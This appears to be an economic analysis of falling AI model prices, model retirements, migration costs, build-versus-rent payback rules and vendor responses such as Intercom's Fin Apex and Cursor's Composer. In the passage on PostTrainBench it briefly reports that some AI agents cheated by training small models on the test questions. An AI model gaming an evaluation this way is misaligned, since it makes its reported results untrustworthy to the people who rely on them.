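| Use | Share of classified tokens | Predicted fall per week | Actual fall per week | Time for share to halve |
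|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 5.7% | 7.8% | 9 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 3.1% | none | no decline |

The formula predicts well on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated θ from data up to May 2025, then tested the predictions on versions that launched later. Across twelve uses, actual declines were 3% faster than predicted, with an interval from 37% slower to 38% faster. The formula is much less accurate for individual uses, and its prediction for translation was clearly wrong.

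Slow adoption probably explains part of that miss. Role-play and translation applications keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, so the measured decline includes a long rise. Measured from each version's peak, role-play versions lose about 6% a week and translation versions about 1%, though this exaggerates the fall because some peaks are just good weeks. Role-play users therefore seem slow both to adopt a version and to leave it. Translation is the only use in which an old frontier version holds its position, possibly because good translation systems score close together in the WMT results.

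### Why large firms move more slowly

Like the price index from the same data, these rates are faster than the whole market's, because the data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. Such companies can be slower to switch. A bank whose compliance staff have approved one model, for example, has to repeat the approval before it changes to another. Developers' own consumer products, such as chat apps, have the opposite effect on the error, because they usually move everybody to a new model on the day of its release.

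Whether switching saves money also depends on volume, because testing a new model costs about the same however often the application uses it. If the regulator saved 0.35 cents a complaint by moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Sol with the same short call, and testing cost $5,000, it would break even after 1.4 million complaints, or about 17 months. A coding company that made 1.4 million such calls a day would break even in a day. Keeping the old model can therefore be sensible for a small application, as long as that model remains on sale.

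A version's revenue can also hold steady while its share falls, because the market is growing. For example, a version with 5% of a market worth $10 million a week earns $500,000 a week. If its share falls 92% over a year, to 0.4%, while the market grows twelvefold to $120 million a week, it still earns $480,000. Those proportions are close to the real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that, among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue was only 8% lower. Much of the lost share therefore reflects new spending on newer versions, and many old customers may have stayed.

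This steadiness may be specific to OpenRouter, whose paid revenue grew much faster than the AI companies' own. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the same loss of share would have cut the median version's revenue by 67% to 78%.

### When the provider withdraws the model

Zhang and colleagues also collected the published retirement dates of 141 text models. Providers gave final notice a median of 11 months after a model's release and stopped serving it a median of 16 months after release. The median time to retirement was 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. By the time of the notice, a version's share had typically fallen to 2.5% of its peak, so the provider lost little by retiring it. On the median timetable, an owner who stayed with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, would get notice in February 2027 and lose access to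 the model in July.

Some users can't switch to a newer model, because a published experiment describes what one particular model did, and nobody can repeat it once that model is no longer available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers, and 42% of them were of a model with a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the 172 papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

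Application owners can switch models, but most do it late. Kim estimates that 82% of the code changes that replaced a retired model came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Human coders judged 40% of the late changes, or about a third of all changes, to be repairs of something that had failed in use. Most of the other late changes were planned updates, perhaps to software that hardly anyone was using. Companies with paying customers may also watch shutdown dates more closely than the public projects in Kim's sample.

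Experience with earlier model retirements didn't help projects replace their models on time. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards. Software that lets an application switch between providers didn't help either, since 70% of the projects that already had it were late.

Longer notice probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Kim found that 89% of the moves away from Claude models were late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, whose retirement came with a year's notice. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, which gave application owners a reason to plan ahead. For five other OpenAI retirements, with six to eight months'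 notice, between 59% and 97% of the moves were late. That is only a little better than the 79% to 98% for Claude models, where application owners had two to four months' notice.

The worst failures were hard to notice. When a model is no longer available, the provider's server returns an error, and some applications turn that error into an apology, a blank result or a made-up default. Coders found such silent failures in 8% of the genuine migrations. One application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's analysis feature failed for weeks before anyone found out.

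Changing the model name doesn't always fix an application whose model has been shut down, because some newer models reject settings that the old one accepted. Only 8% of the applications changed provider, so a shutdown mostly moves customers to a newer model from the same company.

### What a migration costs

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a migration at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint had to move one of its services off Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired. The service answers call-centre staff's questions from a company's own documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Verint has over a dozen products built on language models and faces this kind of migration roughly every 12 months.

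Eleven models passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and location. Verint then ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI because they couldn't reliably produce the XML that the product's software reads. Another three weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too slow, taking a median of 1.7 seconds on one test, compared with 1.2 for the old model.

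Of the five that were left, only Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, was available in every region. It couldn't process files, so Verint chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for that. The company had started with one model and ended up with two to look after. (Verint could run Qwen3-32B on its own machines, where no provider can retire it.)

Grading the answers was the hard part. Three people marked 146 answers together, agreeing on rules for doubtful cases as they went, and Casey and colleagues used those marks to check an automatic grader, which was itself a language model. On Verint's own test questions, the grader accepted 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If c is the true share of correct answers, then:

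share the grader accepts = 0.905c + 0.375(1 − c)

The grader accepts 80% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time and 85% from one that is right 90% of the time, so the measured difference between two models is about half the real one. Casey and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the results are imprecise because so few answers were marked. They estimate that Qwen3-32B is about 10 points better than the old model on Verint's questions, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16.

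Verint got better answers at a lower price, so being forced to change models can bring savings that an owner could have had earlier. The old prompt also worked well with the new model. Casey and colleagues rewrote it for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, and no version was clearly better than the original.

Tursio had a harder time, because it had to move twice as well as rewrite its prompts. Tripathi and colleagues report that it first moved from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025, before GPT-4-32k had closed, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the preview. The preview had also caused new failures, such as added remarks that Tursio's software couldn't interpret. An owner who must move should therefore avoid previews and older models, since a model released a year ago may have only four months left.

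Tursio's prompts may have needed more work than Verint's because the two services are designed differently. Verint's service mainly writes an answer for a person to read, while Tursio makes 33 model calls for each question and feeds the results to other software. If one call in a thousand goes wrong, and any wrong call spoils the result, about 3% of questions fail.

Testing has to go beyond an average score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. To check the method, they shuffled the results between models and found almost no false changes.

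GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, but it did reliably worse on between 5% and 8.3% of the questions. A complaint sorter that switched models could likewise improve overall while getting worse at mortgage complaints.

Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the average score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points. The drop was only 0.04 points when the checker ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the replies would hardly notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would break more often.

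Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models are inconsistent, because questions that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. An easy sorting job should be disrupted far less, but the owner can't know that without a set of test cases, and only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's data mention one.

### Closed services

Providers also close whole hosted services. Microsoft gave customers of its chatbot service LUIS three years' warning that it would close on 1 October 2025 (YutongTie-MSFT, 2022, *Retirement announcement*). After feedback from customers, it extended the deadline by six months (PeytonFraser, 2025, *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality*).

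Microsoft will also retire LUIS's successor, Conversational Language Understanding (CLU), on 31 March 2029, so a customer who left LUIS at the last moment will be able to use CLU for three years. Microsoft now tells CLU customers to move to the models in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building on general models. Customers can still train CLU on labelled sentences, but they can already choose to just describe each intention and have a large language model recognise it.

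Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has closed services too. Some have a final date, while others have moved to what AWS (2026) calls maintenance, where new customers can't sign up but existing ones keep the service and its support.

| Service | Job | Closed to new customers | Ends | Provider's suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft LUIS | Interpret what a chatbot user wants | October 2022 | 31 March 2026 | CLU |
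| Microsoft CLU | The same | no date given | 31 March 2029 | General models in Foundry |
| Microsoft entity linking | Match names in a text to Wikipedia articles | no date given | 1 September 2028 | Microsoft's named entity recognition |
| Amazon Lookout for Vision | Find defects in photographs of products | 10 October 2024 | 31 October 2025 | A defect model that the customer trains |
| Amazon Lookout for Equipment | Predict machine failures | 7 October 2025 | 7 October 2026 | Other AWS tools for detecting anomalies |
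| Amazon Comprehend topic modelling and event detection | Find topics and business events in documents | 30 April 2026 | no date given | General models in Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service |

General models are the suggested replacement for only some of the language services. When AWS closed Lookout for Vision, its *Train custom computer vision defect detection model using Amazon SageMaker* offered customers a ready-made defect model to fine-tune, so they still have a specialised model but do more of the work themselves. According to AWS's *Transitioning off Amazon Lookout for Metrics*, that service, which looked for unusual movements in business figures, was older than several other AWS products that now also detect anomalies. The Lookout closures are therefore poor evidence that cheap general models are replacing specialised ones.

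Microsoft's language services are better evidence. The company's *model lifecycle* documentation for its Chinese cloud lists sentiment analysis, key phrase extraction, summarization and question answering as "legacy capabilities", each with a single supported version. Microsoft will retire sentiment analysis on the same day as CLU. But in May and June 2026 it released new versions of its tool for detecting personal information, so it is still developing at least one narrow language service.

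Moving from a closed service to a general model can change what the customer gets. Comprehend's topic modelling found the topics in a collection of documents on its own, whereas AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* tells customers to list the topics in the prompt. The sample prompt for event detection instructs the model to give nearly everything it finds a confidence score between 0.95 and 0.999, so an application that used to send low-confidence results to a person would find few, if any. The sample instructions for large batches use Claude Sonnet 4. According to Kim, Anthropic retired that model on 15 June 2026, about six weeks after AWS closed the old features to new customers. AWS may keep the model running longer on its own service, but a customer who follows the guide should expect to migrate again soon.

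## When does building a specialised model pay for itself?

A specialised model pays for itself through the money its owner saves by not using a general model. As general models get cheaper, that saving shrinks, and it may disappear before it has covered the cost of building. The most a firm can sensibly spend on building therefore depends on how fast the price of general models falls.

### The payback rule

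Suppose an insurer spends S = $120,000 a year on a general model that sorts its letters. The price of a model good enough for the job falls at a log rate r a year, and the number of letters grows at a log rate v. On this scale a thirteenfold fall is r = ln 13, or 2.56, and a doubling of volume is v = ln 2, or 0.69. If the insurer always moves to the cheapest adequate model, its bill t years from now will run at

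S × e^(−(r − v)t)

dollars a year. Adding this up over all future years gives

total future spending = S / (r − v), if r is greater than v

A specialised system can save at most S/(r − v) in total, so if its build cost F is higher than that, it can't pay for itself even if it costs nothing to run.

| How fast the price falls | r | Total, steady volume | Total, volume doubling yearly | First three years, steady volume |
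|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteenfold a year (the cost of a test score) | 2.56 | $47,000 | $64,000 | $47,000 |
| Fivefold a year (a two-year-old level of performance) | 1.61 | $75,000 | $131,000 | $74,000 |
| 40% a year (Zhu's hedonic index) | 0.51 | $235,000 | no limit | $184,000 |
| 7% a year (a firm that never changes model) | 0.07 | $1.7 million | no limit | $325,000 |

If prices fall thirteenfold a year, the insurer's total future spending comes to less than five months of today's $120,000 annual bill, so a $100,000 project would lose more than half its cost. At Zhu's rate, the same project could pay for itself. Zhu's lowest and highest estimates of the rate, 0.34 and 0.89, give total future spending of $353,000 and $135,000.

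Growth matters most when prices fall slowly. If the number of letters doubles each year while the price falls 40%, the annual bill rises by a fifth. Total spending then grows without limit, so a specialised model eventually pays for itself whatever it cost to build. If the price instead falls fivefold a year, the bill shrinks by 60% a year even with the same growth, and the total never exceeds $131,000. Few jobs double in volume every year for long, and an insurer's post probably won't.

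The $1.7 million in the last row is about fourteen years of spending at today's rate. No provider is likely to keep a model on sale that long, since the median model goes off sale 16 months after release. A firm in this position should try a cheaper model before considering building a specialised one, because switching may get it most of the saving for much less money.

S also has to be based on the price of the cheapest model that can do the job today. At 3.6 cents a letter on Claude Fable 5.2, $120,000 pays for about 3.3 million letters. If Claude Haiku 5.5 could sort them well enough, the bill would be $1,500 a year at today's price, and if that price fell thirteenfold a year, the total over all future years would be under $600.

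Economists met the same problem with computers. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, found that a used PC sold for a third of its original price within two years, although it could still do exactly the same calculations. Most of the loss came from cheaper replacements. They work with a standard formula for the yearly cost of owning equipment:

user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation − rate of price change)

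A falling price makes the last term negative, so subtracting it raises the cost of ownership. Rearranging the same formula and leaving out interest and wear gives the payback rule. If the price falls thirteenfold a year and interest is 10%, a $100,000 system must initially save $266,000 a year to pay for itself. Interest makes little difference when prices fall that fast, lowering the insurer's total only from $47,000 to $45,000. When prices fall more slowly, at r = 0.07, the same interest rate cuts the total from $1.7 million to about $706,000.

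### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the insurer moves to a cheaper model as soon as one appears. If it switches once a year instead, it pays today's price for the whole first year and spends S/(1 − e^(−r)) in total. That is $130,000 if prices fall thirteenfold a year, $150,000 if they fall fivefold and $300,000 at r = 0.51. The first figure is nearly three times the rule's $47,000, so when prices fall quickly, the rule makes building look less worthwhile than it would be for an insurer that switches yearly.

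Each switch also has a cost of its own, which favours building too. Suppose it is $10,000. After one switch at thirteenfold a year the insurer's bill is about $9,200, and a second switch would take more than a year to earn back its cost. The insurer would do better to stay put until the provider retires the model. (The owner of a specialised model has to test as well whenever it retrains.)

Most systems are eventually retired because the product closes or the job changes, and a shorter life makes a specialised model less likely to pay for itself. In the table, three years of use captures nearly all the savings when prices fall quickly, but only a fifth of them at r = 0.07.

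Very cheap systems can pay for themselves within a short life. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which describes software for running a personal assistant on the user's own device, reports a one-time cost of $15.60 for a cloud model to work out a good set-up. Using Claude Opus 4.6 to answer the queries instead costs 0.9 cents each. At 100 queries a day, the cloud model would cost 21 times as much as the set-up over a year, but it is cheaper for use shorter than about a month. If the cloud price fell thirteenfold over that year, the ratio would drop from 21 to about 7.6, and the set-up would still pay for itself.

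**Running cost.** A specialised model needs a computer to run on, and that expense weakens the case for building one. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates how many tokens a rented chip must process each month to be cheaper than a general model. If the general model costs 60 cents per million tokens, the break-even volume is about 3.7 billion tokens a month. At 15 cents it is 14.9 billion, because a price four times lower requires four times the volume. Both are well above the volume a single chip handled in the tests.

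Those numbers imply a chip cost of about $27,000 a year. Call it c. The insurer should run its own system only while the general model would cost more than c, so the most it can afford to spend on building is

[S − c − c × ln(S/c)] / r

With steady volume, the insurer's own system saves $21,000 in total if prices fall thirteenfold a year, $33,000 if they fall fivefold and $103,000 at r = 0.51. Each figure is 44% of the simple total. At the thirteenfold rate, the general model's annual bill drops below $27,000 after seven months, and from then on the insurer saves money by switching its own system off. Cheaper chips would delay that point somewhat by making its own system less expensive to run.

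Idle time also raises the cost of each request to a self-hosted model. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* puts the break-even point between one such model and its cheaper commercial rivals at 1.5 to 2 requests a second. Even 1.5 a second is 47 million requests a year, 14 times the number of letters the insurer handles.

Published comparisons that favour owning the hardware go out of date quickly. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) found that a $2,000 graphics card running Magistral Small, a small open-weight model, would pay for itself within three months against any of five commercial models. The card handles about 95 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $47.50 at GPT-6 Luna's price, so it would now take at least 42 months to pay for itself, not counting electricity.

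Better accuracy can be a stronger reason to build a specialised model than any saving on tokens. If a wrongly sorted letter wastes $1 of staff time, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $33,000 a year on 3.3 million letters. Over three years that is about $100,000, more than twice the insurer's entire token saving if prices fall thirteenfold a year. Falling token prices don't reduce this benefit, although a better general model might. By the same arithmetic, a specialised system that is one point less accurate than the general model would be a mistake for this insurer at almost any price.

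*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) describes a case in which accuracy is the deciding reason to build a specialised model. Meher fine-tuned a small open model to sort reports of terrorist attacks by type, using $5 to $15 of computing. On a sample of 2,000 reports, the weakest of three fine-tuned models got 72.9% right, compared with 65.9% for the best commercial general model. Running a general model once on all 37,709 test reports would have cost between $3.77 and $18.85, depending on the model, so fine-tuning saves little or nothing on a single pass. It saves more if a researcher reruns the job many times.

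Part of the gap comes from how Meher set up the test. The fine-tuned models learned from about 170,000 incidents that people had labelled, while the general models had no examples. The general models did worst on the category "Unknown", where the three commercial models Meher reports scored between 0.03 and 0.09 out of 1, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for two of the fine-tuned ones. A model can't infer what human coders mean by "Unknown" without examples, so including a few in the prompt might well have helped.

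### Build, rent or wait

A firm that expects a specialised model to become cheaper to build can also choose to build it later. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) quotes Nathan Rosenberg's 1976 argument that expected improvements heavily influence the best time to adopt a technology.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, calculates whether someone with a long calculation should start now or wait and buy a faster computer. It assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a calculation that would take N months today should start at once if N is under 26 (18/ln 2). For anything longer, the best delay is 26 × ln(N/26) months. A 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if its owner first waits a year.

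The same formula applies to building a system, with F/B in place of N and 1/f in place of the 26 months. F is what the system costs to build today, B is what it would be worth per year, and f is the log rate at which the cost falls. F/B is therefore the time the system would take to earn back today's cost. If building costs halve every year, 1/f is about 17 months, and a project that would pay for itself in less time than that should start now.

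Suppose the insurer's staff do a job by hand, and a system to do it would cost $200,000 today or $100,000 in a year.

- If the system would be worth $60,000 a year, waiting a year saves $100,000 and gives up $60,000, so the insurer is $40,000 better off by waiting.
- If it would be worth $150,000 a year, waiting gives up more than it saves, and the insurer is $50,000 worse off.

The second case changes if the insurer can rent a general model to do the job in the meantime. If that model is worth $110,000 a year after its fees, the insurer gives up only $40,000 by waiting to build, so it should rent now and build later. Cheap general models make this option available for many more jobs than before.

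For a system whose only purpose is to save tokens, waiting usually means never building. If prices fall thirteenfold a year, 92% of all the savings come in the first year. The insurer that waits a year would have only about $3,600 of savings left, so the project wouldn't pay for itself even at half the building cost.

These cases treat the future as known. When it isn't, a firm should require more than a bare profit before it commits, because waiting lets it avoid a bad investment. McDonald and Siegel (*The Value of Waiting to Invest*, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, the best policy was to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. Their model assumes that benefits and costs vary randomly over time. Token savings mostly shrink, which makes waiting less attractive, so the twofold rule suits a specialised model built for a new job better than one that replaces a general model.

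Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a firm that can deploy a full system now, run a small pilot to learn from, or wait. The best choice depends on how much of the later progress in AI a deployed system can absorb without being rebuilt. In one example, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as useful by the second date. Deploying is then worth −0.10 on the paper's scale if the system absorbs 20% of the improvement and 0.36 if it absorbs 80%, compared with 0.12 for a pilot and 0.01 for waiting. Deploying becomes better than piloting when the system can absorb a little under half of the improvement.

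If the expected improvement increases to 2.4 times, the pilot's value rises to 0.73, while the 20% system is worth only 0.02. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to put off a full commitment. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but the logic doesn't depend on them.

A fine-tuned model holds its value poorly, because only its labelled examples and test cases can be reused with a better base model. A firm that is unsure whether to build one can collect these first and use them to test general models.

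### Building is getting cheaper too

Falling prices also make specialised models cheaper to build, since general models can now label the examples and write the code. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to read hospital reports of head scans and record whether a bleed in the brain was recent or old. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real reports for $4.88. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model, on those labels took 1 hour 39 minutes on one chip and cost $1.17.

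On 100 reports that radiologists had marked, the tuned model's F1 score was 0.845, against 0.850 for GPT-4o and 0.667 for the untuned Gemma. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse than GPT-4o to 1 point better. The tuned model also picked up weaknesses from GPT-4o's labels, and both models were poor at recognising old bleeds. Models tuned on reports that GPT-4o had invented, rather than on real reports it had labelled, did no better than the untuned Gemma.

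Mansuri and colleagues calculate that the $6 outlay pays for itself over three years at about 900 reports a year. This estimate is too optimistic for most hospitals.

The calculation spreads the cost of an $8,000 chip over about 18 million reports a year, and 900 reports would take the chip 12 minutes. A hospital that bought the chip for this job alone would need about 1.1 million reports a year to recover its price in saved GPT-4o fees.

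It also leaves out the doctors. A resident labelled each of the 100 reports used to steer the training, and a senior radiologist checked them. At two minutes a reading and $100 an hour, that work costs about $670, over a hundred times the $6. Even with a free chip, the break-even point rises to roughly 100,000 reports a year. (The doctors also marked the 100 test reports, but a hospital that rented a general model would need those too.)

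The calculation also assumes that GPT-4o's price stays the same for three years. Reading one report costs 0.24 cents on GPT-4o and about 0.016 cents on the hospital's own chip. The same tokens would cost about 0.01 cents on GPT-6 Luna, so if Luna is accurate enough, the hospital's chip no longer saves money. A much better reason to build this system is that it keeps patients' records inside the hospital and uses a model that never changes.

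Longer tasks show the same pattern. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained small models to hold whole conversations, such as taking an insurance claim, on examples that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Each model cost $50 to $80 to make, and a team with eight top-end chips could rebuild one in 30 to 50 minutes when the procedure changed. Sonnet rated the two larger models at 87% to 98% of its own quality, and GPT-4.1 gave similar ratings. All the customers in these conversations were simulated.

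Dennis and colleagues report that a model pays for itself within 500 conversations. On their travel-booking task, a conversation cost 13.3 cents with Sonnet and 0.1 cents with the small model, so recovering the $50 to $80 cost of building the small model takes about 380 to 600 conversations. Haiku 5.5 is priced at a thirtieth of Sonnet 4.5. If it could follow the procedure equally well, breaking even would take about 15,000 to 23,000 conversations. This estimate assumes that the small model's chip is always busy.

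General models can also do the technical work. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), an agent wrote every line of 26 specialised programs for turning raw scanner data into images. That part took people a matter of hours and used about 134 hours of chip time. But the code describing the scanner's geometry, which all 26 programs depended on, needed many rounds of supervision and took most of the human effort.

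Agents can also train models, though less reliably. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to improve small open models. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for versions tuned by the models' developers. On the narrow task of calling software tools correctly, one agent's model scored 89% and beat the developer's version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, so an owner who has an agent train a model needs a test set that the agent never sees. The agents tested were from early 2026, and newer ones are probably better.

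People mostly still have to decide what the system should do, connect it to everything else and check the results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar point about business software in general, which coding agents make cheaper to build without removing the need to check how it behaves. Labelling can also remain a real expense. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compared Laya, an open model that chooses among written options, with a commercial rival. Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples to match the rival in three subject areas, and never matched it in a fourth. At 30 seconds a label and $30 an hour, labelling that many examples would cost between about $60 and $2,000.

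The cost of staff time doesn't fall with the price of tokens, so it sets a minimum size for a project. Suppose checking and connecting a system takes $5,000 of staff time, and everything else is free. By the payback rule, to break even, the firm must already be spending at least $12,800 a year on a general model if prices fall thirteenfold a year, $8,000 if they fall fivefold, or $2,550 at r = 0.51. The example regulator spends $450 a year on Haiku 5.5, so it would lose money in all three cases.

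## How have companies that sell AI applications responded?

A company that sells an AI application pays less to run it when models get cheaper, but it can rarely keep all of the savings. Its rivals' costs fall too, some customers become able to build the tool themselves, and the companies that make the models can sell a competing product.

### Where the saving goes

Suppose a vendor charges the insurer $150,000 a year to sort its letters. The vendor spends $120,000 on model calls and $20,000 on support, leaving a $10,000 profit. Model prices then fall thirteenfold, so the calls cost $9,200.

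At the old price, the vendor would make a profit of $120,800 a year. But a rival with the same costs can offer the service for $100,000, the vendor can cut its price to $80,000, and so on until the price reaches about $39,200, where either company would make the same $10,000 profit the vendor made before. The insurer gets the entire saving, and the vendor's revenue falls by 74%.

The vendor can keep part of the saving if leaving is expensive. If switching to the rival would cost the insurer $30,000 in testing and new connections, the vendor can charge up to $30,000 more than the rival in the first year. But the insurer's option to build its own tool limits the price. If the insurer could call the model itself for $9,200 and maintain the system with $25,000 of staff time, it would pay more than $34,200 only for something better or safer than its own version.

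*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that model providers can pass savings from caching on to customers, keep them as margin or spend them on quality, and that the split depends on how competitive the market is.

Some customers build their own tools. In a McKinsey survey quoted in *The Customer Is the Builder*, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up a software purchase or paid feature that its own staff could build with coding agents instead. The survey results, from May and June 2026, don't include how much money was involved or whether the tools worked. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These investment figures predate the newest coding agents. They also value in-house software by developers' pay, so they wouldn't show an increase in what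 the same staff can build.

The first version of an application is now very quick to make. In autumn 2026, the open-source project Craft produced 12 applications aimed at products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, totaling 2.6 million lines of code, in 12 days of public work. According to the project's own roadmaps, the typical application is 50% ready for real work.

The model makers have also moved into applications. In early 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant that can read and edit a user's files, and followed it with plug-ins for legal work. As a result, according to Fortune (2026), software companies face competition from cheaper and more capable alternatives "in parts of their workflows".

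### Chegg: a product that general models replaced

Chegg sells students subscriptions to homework help, including a large library of worked answers. A general AI model can write such answers on request, often for free. Webull (2026) lists Chegg's revenue by quarter, and Barchart (2026) reports that it fell a further 50.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Chegg's revenue |
|---|---|
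| Q4 2024 | $143.5 million |
| Q1 2025 | $121.4 million |
| Q2 2025 | $105.1 million |
| Q3 2025 | $77.7 million |
| Q4 2025 | $72.7 million |
| Q2 2026 | about $52 million |

Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that AI had "created real headwinds for this company". The breakdown of sales supports him. *Chegg Stock Drops After Q4 Report Shows Major YoY Revenue Decline* (Kollmann, 2026) reports that revenue from job-skills courses grew 11% to $17.7 million in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue from everything else Chegg sells fell by about 57%, from roughly $127 million to $55 million.

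Students' preference for chatbots is only part of Chegg's problem. Analysts also blame Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions at the top of the search page, so fewer students click through to Chegg. That would have hurt the company even if its answers were still better than the chatbots'.

Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, has had a similar but milder decline. In its latest reported quarter, active buyers fell 21.9% from a year earlier and marketplace revenue fell 15.5%. Its managers blamed AI for part of the drop in easily automated work. The remaining buyers spent more on average, which suggests that small, simple jobs disappeared first.

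### Intercom: from scripts to general models to its own

Intercom sells customer-service software. Its earlier chatbots needed hard-coded conversation flows or hand-picked answers, according to Sacra's *Intercom AI-native resolution pivot*. In 2023 it launched Fin, an agent that reads a company's support documents and answers open-ended questions. Fin ran on OpenAI's GPT models and later on Claude Sonnet 4.0. VentureBeat reports that Fin resolved 23% of conversations at launch and averaged 67% by early 2026. Better general models very likely caused much of this increase, though Intercom was also improving its own software.

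Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. Two million resolutions a week at that price come to about $103 million a year, which fits the company's statement that Fin was close to $100 million in recurring revenue.

The company then replaced the general model. In March 2026 it announced Fin Apex 1.0, which it had trained on its own customer-service records, starting from an open-weight model. It won't name the base. Intercom says Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model and resolves more:

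- Fin Apex 1.0: 73.1% of issues
- GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5: 71.1%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 69.6%

Intercom measured all of these figures itself, inside software it had tuned for years, and it bills customers for each resolution. No outside tester appears to have checked the figures. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* adds that one large gaming customer went from 68% to 75% overnight, but Intercom chose which customer to mention, so that result is probably better than typical.

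Even on Intercom's figures, the accuracy gain alone wouldn't pay for the model. Raising the resolution rate by two percentage points from 71.1% would increase revenue by 2.8%, or about $2.8 million a year. If a frontier model cost 10 cents per resolution (an illustrative figure), cutting that cost by four fifths would save another $8 million. Intercom's AI group has about 60 people, who at $300,000 each would cost $18 million. The investment makes financial sense only because Fin was growing 3.5-fold a year and the group also builds other models.

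One of Intercom's models summarises each customer's problem. Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, says the company had been spending $250,000 a month on that task with GPT before it fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. On its Fin website, Intercom claims a much smaller saving for the summariser, 12.5% against frontier models, which would be about $31,000 a month on the original bill. General models have become much cheaper in the meantime, so the two figures may use different comparison models, and the $250,000 in the title is not a reliable guide to the current saving.

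Intercom didn't change customers' prices when Apex arrived. It faces well-funded rivals, so the example of the insurer's vendor suggests that Fin's $0.99 price should be falling. But buyers may be comparing that price with the cost of an employee. At $30 an hour, a six-minute conversation with an employee costs $3, so Fin looks cheap whatever the tokens cost. I expect that to last until a rival with a similar resolution rate competes on price.

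### Cursor: an open-weight base and an 86% price cut

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It first relied on other companies' models, and by 2026 it was competing with two of its main suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic. That March it released Composer 2, a model that turned out to be Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 with further training.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Score on CursorBench |
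|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | $3.50 / $17.50 | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | $0.50 / $2.50 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 / $25.00 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | 63.9 |

The scores come from The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). CursorBench is Cursor's own test, so a small lead over Opus 4.6 means little. The price cut is more certain. Composer 2 costs buyers 86% less than a model Cursor had released only a month before.

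Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base model, and Cursor spent 85% of its computing budget on further training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task. Cursor's claim to near-frontier coding at a low price is therefore better supported than Intercom's claim to lead in customer service, mainly because an outside group has tested it.

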